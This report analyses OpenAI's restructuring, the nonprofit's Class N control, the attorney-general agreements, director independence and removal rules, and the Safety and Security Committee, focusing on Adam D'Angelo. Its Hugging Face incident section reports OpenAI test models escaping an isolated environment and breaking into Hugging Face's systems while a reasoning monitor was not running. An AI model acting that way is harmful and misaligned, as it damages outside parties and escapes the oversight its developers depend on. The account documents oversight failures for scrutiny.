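The twelve former employees wrote that OpenAI's leaders had told staff for years that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have joined competitors. They recalled a staff meeting in late 2020 at which Altman described the nonprofit's oversight as "paramount" for safety. They argued that ending that control would betray the trust of people who had joined OpenAI because of it. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added in a declaration that Altman was "a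 person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticising the company.

OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. It said it was only turning its existing for-profit arm into a PBC, the form that xAI and Anthropic already used. It also noted that some of the twelve, including Markov, now worked at Anthropic, which was a fair warning about possible bias. But OpenAI didn't address their main complaint, that it had promised the nonprofit would keep control, which the nonprofit would have lost under the December plan. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI was also incomplete, since neither company had started as a charity.

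The brief from the twelve former employees was useful mainly as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had presented nonprofit control as a lasting commitment, and that people had made career decisions based on it. It could not have won the case for Musk, because a recruiting pitch to researchers does not create a trust in favour of a donor.

Later in April, the coalition Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Appealing to the attorneys general was more promising than Musk's lawsuit because enforcing a charity's purpose is their job and the signatories did not need to prove any loss of their own.

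The letter's first main argument was that nonprofit control protected the mission. The attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to put the mission first, but under the December plan the public would have had no comparable way to hold the people running the business accountable. The signatories also warned that investors' profits would no longer be capped and that AGI would no longer belong to the nonprofit.

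OpenAI answered that its board intended to strengthen the nonprofit, and that any change would be made so that the broader public could benefit from AI. Altman's return in November 2023 shows that legal control can be weak in practice when staff are ready to leave. OpenAI could also have cited this, but it is a better argument for strengthening the board's position than for giving up its powers, since a board with no legal control would have had even less influence.

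The signatories' other main argument was that no price could make up for the loss of control. OpenAI had not been founded to raise money for good causes. A charity that sold its control for $100 billion could pay for a great deal of safety research or health care, but it could not order the company to delay a dangerous model. OpenAI answered in its December plan that a large stake would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in history. Which side is right depends on whether the nonprofit would ever use its control against the company's commercial interests, because if it never would, it would be better off with the money.

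About two weeks after the letter appeared, the board dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Taylor did not mention the former employees when he explained the change. Given the timing, the letter may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general had already been examining the plan for months.

### D'Angelo in the court record

D'Angelo was not a defendant when the case went to trial. The four defendants were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Tolomia (2026). Musk had shown he was willing to sue people connected with the board by also naming Reid Hoffman, a former director, in his November 2024 complaint. But his proposed remedies would have removed only Altman and Brockman.

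Press accounts of the trial do not name D'Angelo as a witness. It is unclear whether lawyers questioned him under oath beforehand, and no deposition transcript appears to be public. He comes up in other people's evidence, such as Brockman's testimony about D'Angelo's conflict of interest. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever discusses D'Angelo's probable part in commissioning the memo about Altman. That evidence concerns the 2023 dismissal and D'Angelo's ties to Quora, not what he did during the restructuring.

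No known filing criticises D'Angelo's own conduct in the restructuring, but this is only weak evidence in his favour, because neither Musk nor the former employees needed to show what an individual independent director had argued for in board meetings. Musk's case concerned promises made mostly before D'Angelo joined the board in 2018, and the people who had allegedly grown rich by breaking them. The former employees objected to the plan and, in Markov's case, to Altman.

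## How much control the nonprofit kept, and how it has been used

The OpenAI Foundation still chooses OpenAI Group's directors and can stop the company from releasing a model. It influences most other business decisions mainly through those directors, nearly all of whom also sit on its own board. D'Angelo sits on both boards. He also belongs to the committee that can stop a release, which gives him more formal say over safety than most of his colleagues have.

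### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025, the day before the restructuring closed. California agreed not to oppose the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had supplied accurate information and would carry out a list of commitments. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a state court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with terms that largely match California's.

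The nonprofit's control comes from Class N stock, which only it holds. As long as it keeps this stock, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove directors, a power it shares with other shareholders. OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or make changes that specifically harm the Class N rights.

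Other shareholders would have difficulty taking these rights away, but the nonprofit's board could give them up. It would have to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control or to a cut in the nonprofit's Class N rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto.

The agreements also changed the duties of OpenAI Group's directors. They balance the mission against other interests on ordinary business, as in any PBC, but may consider only the mission on safety and security. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a clause in the company's charter that protects directors from liability for following this rule. A shareholder who lost money because the directors held back a dangerous model would therefore have little chance of winning a lawsuit against them.

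OpenAI describes the outcome as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Fried and Reiter think the nonprofit's directors lost very little power, because the same self-selecting group runs both organisations and Delaware courts will uphold almost any balance that informed, disinterested directors strike between profit and mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the new arrangement a significant downgrade, because the nonprofit used to manage the whole business and now has a direct say mainly over safety. It gives lobbying as an example of a decision where the mission would not have to come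 first if it conflicted with profit.

These assessments are compatible because the restructuring left the directors free to favour the mission but removed much of their obligation to do so. Fried and Reiter ask whether investors could force the directors to pursue profit, and investors mostly could not. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone could force the directors to put the mission first, and except on safety, that is now mostly impossible.

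### Removing a director

OpenAI Group had nine directors in early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026): Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, and two executives who joined in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. The nonprofit's board can remove any of them by its own vote.

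The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the full board in any twelve months. On a nine-seat board, they could remove three directors, which would leave a majority of six in place, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Removing a majority would take a second round of removals the following year, and the nonprofit would fill those seats too. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite". Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could use it against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. The threat of removal could make an individual director more cautious even if it could never change who controls the board.

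Not For Private Gain suggests that the nonprofit's 26% stake makes removal harder. If all shares counted, the nonprofit could not block a removal alone, since that would take more than a third of the votes. But if it opposed a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote in favor. Fried and Reiter instead read the charter's two-thirds requirement as applying only to shares the nonprofit does not hold, which would mean its own stake has no effect. Their reading is more specific about whose votes count and is probably right.

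On that reading, Microsoft mattered more than the nonprofit when the restructuring closed. If every share carries one vote, Microsoft's 27% was about 36% of the shares the nonprofit did not hold, enough to block a removal by itself. Microsoft may have lost that power when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares and Microsoft bought none of them, its 36% fell to about 30%.

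If shareholders removed D'Angelo, he would lose only his seat on OpenAI Group's board. They have no vote on the nonprofit's board or its committees, so he could keep reviewing the company's models.

Firing the chief executive has also become harder. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) cites Schizer, Musk's expert witness, as finding that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. In November 2023, four of six directors were enough. If the newsletter has the rule right, a board with eight non-employee directors would need six votes, so D'Angelo and any two others could block Altman's dismissal. The nonprofit could get around this by replacing the company's directors, but largely the same people would make that decision.

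### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as members, and asked it to review the company's safety processes within 90 days. That September, Altman and Taylor left the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and Nakasone joined, while D'Angelo and Seligman stayed. OpenAI names only Kolter, as chair, in its later description of the structure.

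Under the attorney general agreements, the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all of that board's meetings and gets the same information as its directors. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract that in effect gives the committee a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

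The release of OpenAI's Astra model shows how D'Angelo's duties interact. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might have critical ability in cyber operations, the highest level in its risk framework. The company paused some work on the model until it had stronger security. Releasing Astra could earn a great deal of money, but it could also help people attack computer systems.

As a member of the committee, D'Angelo must consider whether a release would serve the mission, and he can vote to halt it if it would not. As a director of the nonprofit, he has the same duty to the mission and a say in whether OpenAI Group's directors keep their seats. As a director of OpenAI Group, he would normally weigh shareholders' interests too, but because this is a safety decision he may consider only the mission, so his duty is the same on both boards. The rule also excludes "any other interest", which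 covers Quora's interest in offering new OpenAI models on Poe. It is not publicly known whether the committee voted on Astra or, if it did, how D'Angelo voted.

His duties on the two boards differ on decisions that are only partly about safety. For example, OpenAI Group might have to divide its computing power between a popular product and further tests of Astra. If its board treated this as a safety question, directors could consider only the mission. If the board treated it as ordinary budgeting, D'Angelo could also consider shareholders' interests when acting as a director of OpenAI Group, but his duty at the nonprofit would still be to the mission. OpenAI has not explained publicly where it draws this line. The committee can settle some cases itself, because the agreements class all its actions and decisions as safety and security matters.

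Dual directors must take annual training from OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each board. The training can help a director recognise which duty applies, but because the two boards have almost all the same members, it cannot help the nonprofit's board disagree with the company's.

### Whether D'Angelo counts as independent

The agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or a manager and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's board decides whether a director qualifies.

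D'Angelo clearly meets the first requirement. It is less clear whether he meets the second, because Quora buys models from OpenAI and competes with it for chatbot users. His move from chief executive to executive chair in November 2026 did not end either relationship. Read literally, the test covers any interest that *could* compromise a director's judgment, and D'Angelo's could, at least on prices and consumer products. The risk is smaller on safety, since Poe also sells access to other companies' models and depends less on any single OpenAI release.

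OpenAI nevertheless lists him as independent. Its board may have decided that the connection is too small to matter, or that he can manage it by recusing himself, but it has not published its reasoning. One practical argument for some leniency is that a board that excluded everyone with business ties to a company as large as OpenAI would have few technology executives to choose from.

The leniency towards D'Angelo is part of a wider pattern. Not For Private Gain counted six OpenAI directors with commercial ties to the company or its market. Besides D'Angelo and Altman, they are Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models; Ogunlesi, whose firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres; and Vélez and Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers. If none of the six were independent, OpenAI Group would have three independent directors out of nine, two short of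 a majority. If Altman were the only exception, it would have eight. Whether OpenAI keeps its commitment to an independent majority therefore depends largely on how its board judges its own members.

### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on May 12, 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

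This partly answers Weissman's objection. Kolter was under oath and, as chair, was well placed to know, but he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays may also date from before the restructuring, because the committee had existed since 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the delays mattered little to them. A long delay to an important product while a competitor was gaining ground would be a better test. D'Angelo's part in these requests is unknown.

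The committee's resources give more reason for doubt. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of the nonprofit's staff worked on oversight of OpenAI Group. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

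Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the staff, research and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge, and the nonprofit's board has the final word on what is needed if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's board shares the responsibility, and D'Angelo is a member of both the committee and the board. The committee may have support that OpenAI has not disclosed, but the nonprofit has announced its grantmaking hires and would have had good reason to announce hires for the committee too.

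### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Warning signs dated back to May. In late June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. According to a Reuters report cited by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

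OpenAI acknowledged that a monitoring system it uses to check models' reasoning had not run on these tests. It said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. In August it announced stronger safeguards, a slower pace of training, and an update to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when OpenAI considers a model safe to release. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

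The committee's only known action is overseeing the investigation. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether the committee had any part in the decision to slow training. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That rating goes somewhat beyond the evidence. OpenAI's precautions failed in this incident, but the rule governs what directors may consider, and there is no evidence that any director put profit ahead of safety. Staff may have made the important decisions without the board's knowledge.

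If so, the committee has a different problem, which is that its best-known power is to halt a release, and these models did their damage before release. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have imposed conditions on the tests, but only if it had known enough about them in time. Part-time directors with no staff of their own would depend on the company for that information.

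Fried and Reiter give other reasons to expect restraint from the nonprofit's directors. Competitors could release similar models anyway, and engineers could take a halted project to another company. A profitable OpenAI Group also gives the nonprofit more money for causes its directors care about. They add that a bold intervention can backfire. In their account, the 2023 dismissal endangered investors' money, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left. They also presume that OpenAI chose the newer directors partly because they would behave differently, but D'Angelo is not one of those directors.

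### Paul Christiano and the second director

When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add another. As of early September 2026, it had not done so, and Vélez and Vince had joined both boards. OpenAI has since appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

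Whether Christiano's appointment meets the requirement depends partly on which state's wording applies. According to the summary in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025), at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano satisfies this if he sits only on the nonprofit's board and joined it by October 28, 2026.

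California's memorandum requires "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, D'Angelo or another dual director from that time would have to leave OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI seems to have understood it this way, since it wrote that a second director would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone. If "current" means a director in office at the deadline, a newcomer such as Christiano could qualify.

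The second reading serves the rule's purpose better, because someone who has never been a director of the company has no such role to give up. Not For Private Gain asked in November 2025 for a new, independent director with expertise in safety oversight, and an attorney general would have little reason to reject such a director on a technicality. But one appointment does not solve the problem of overlapping boards. If Christiano is the only change since September, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

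### The annual report and a stock market listing

OpenAI Group must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had published no report by early September 2026, and Not For Private Gain expected the first in late October, around the anniversary of the restructuring. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The agreements do not specify what the report must contain, so a list of grants and popular products might be enough. Not For Private Gain asked for much more, including how OpenAI defines a safety decision, when the committee has delayed models, and what it knew before the Hugging Face incident.

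A stock market listing, which OpenAI has reportedly put off until the first half of 2027, would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The Class N stock carries the right to appoint directors, and selling ordinary shares in OpenAI Group to the public does not reduce that right. Bankers or large investors could press for weaker Class N rights before a listing, but the nonprofit would have to agree and give California 21 days' notice. The committee's right of approval is less certain because it rests on the unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right would survive a listing.

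A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue directors over how they balance profit and the mission. Shareholders now need 2% of the shares to sue, a stake that would be worth about $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Delaware law lowers the threshold to $2 million of shares for a listed company, so many more investors could sue. Such lawsuits would still be hard to win, and the charter would still protect D'Angelo and the other directors on safety.
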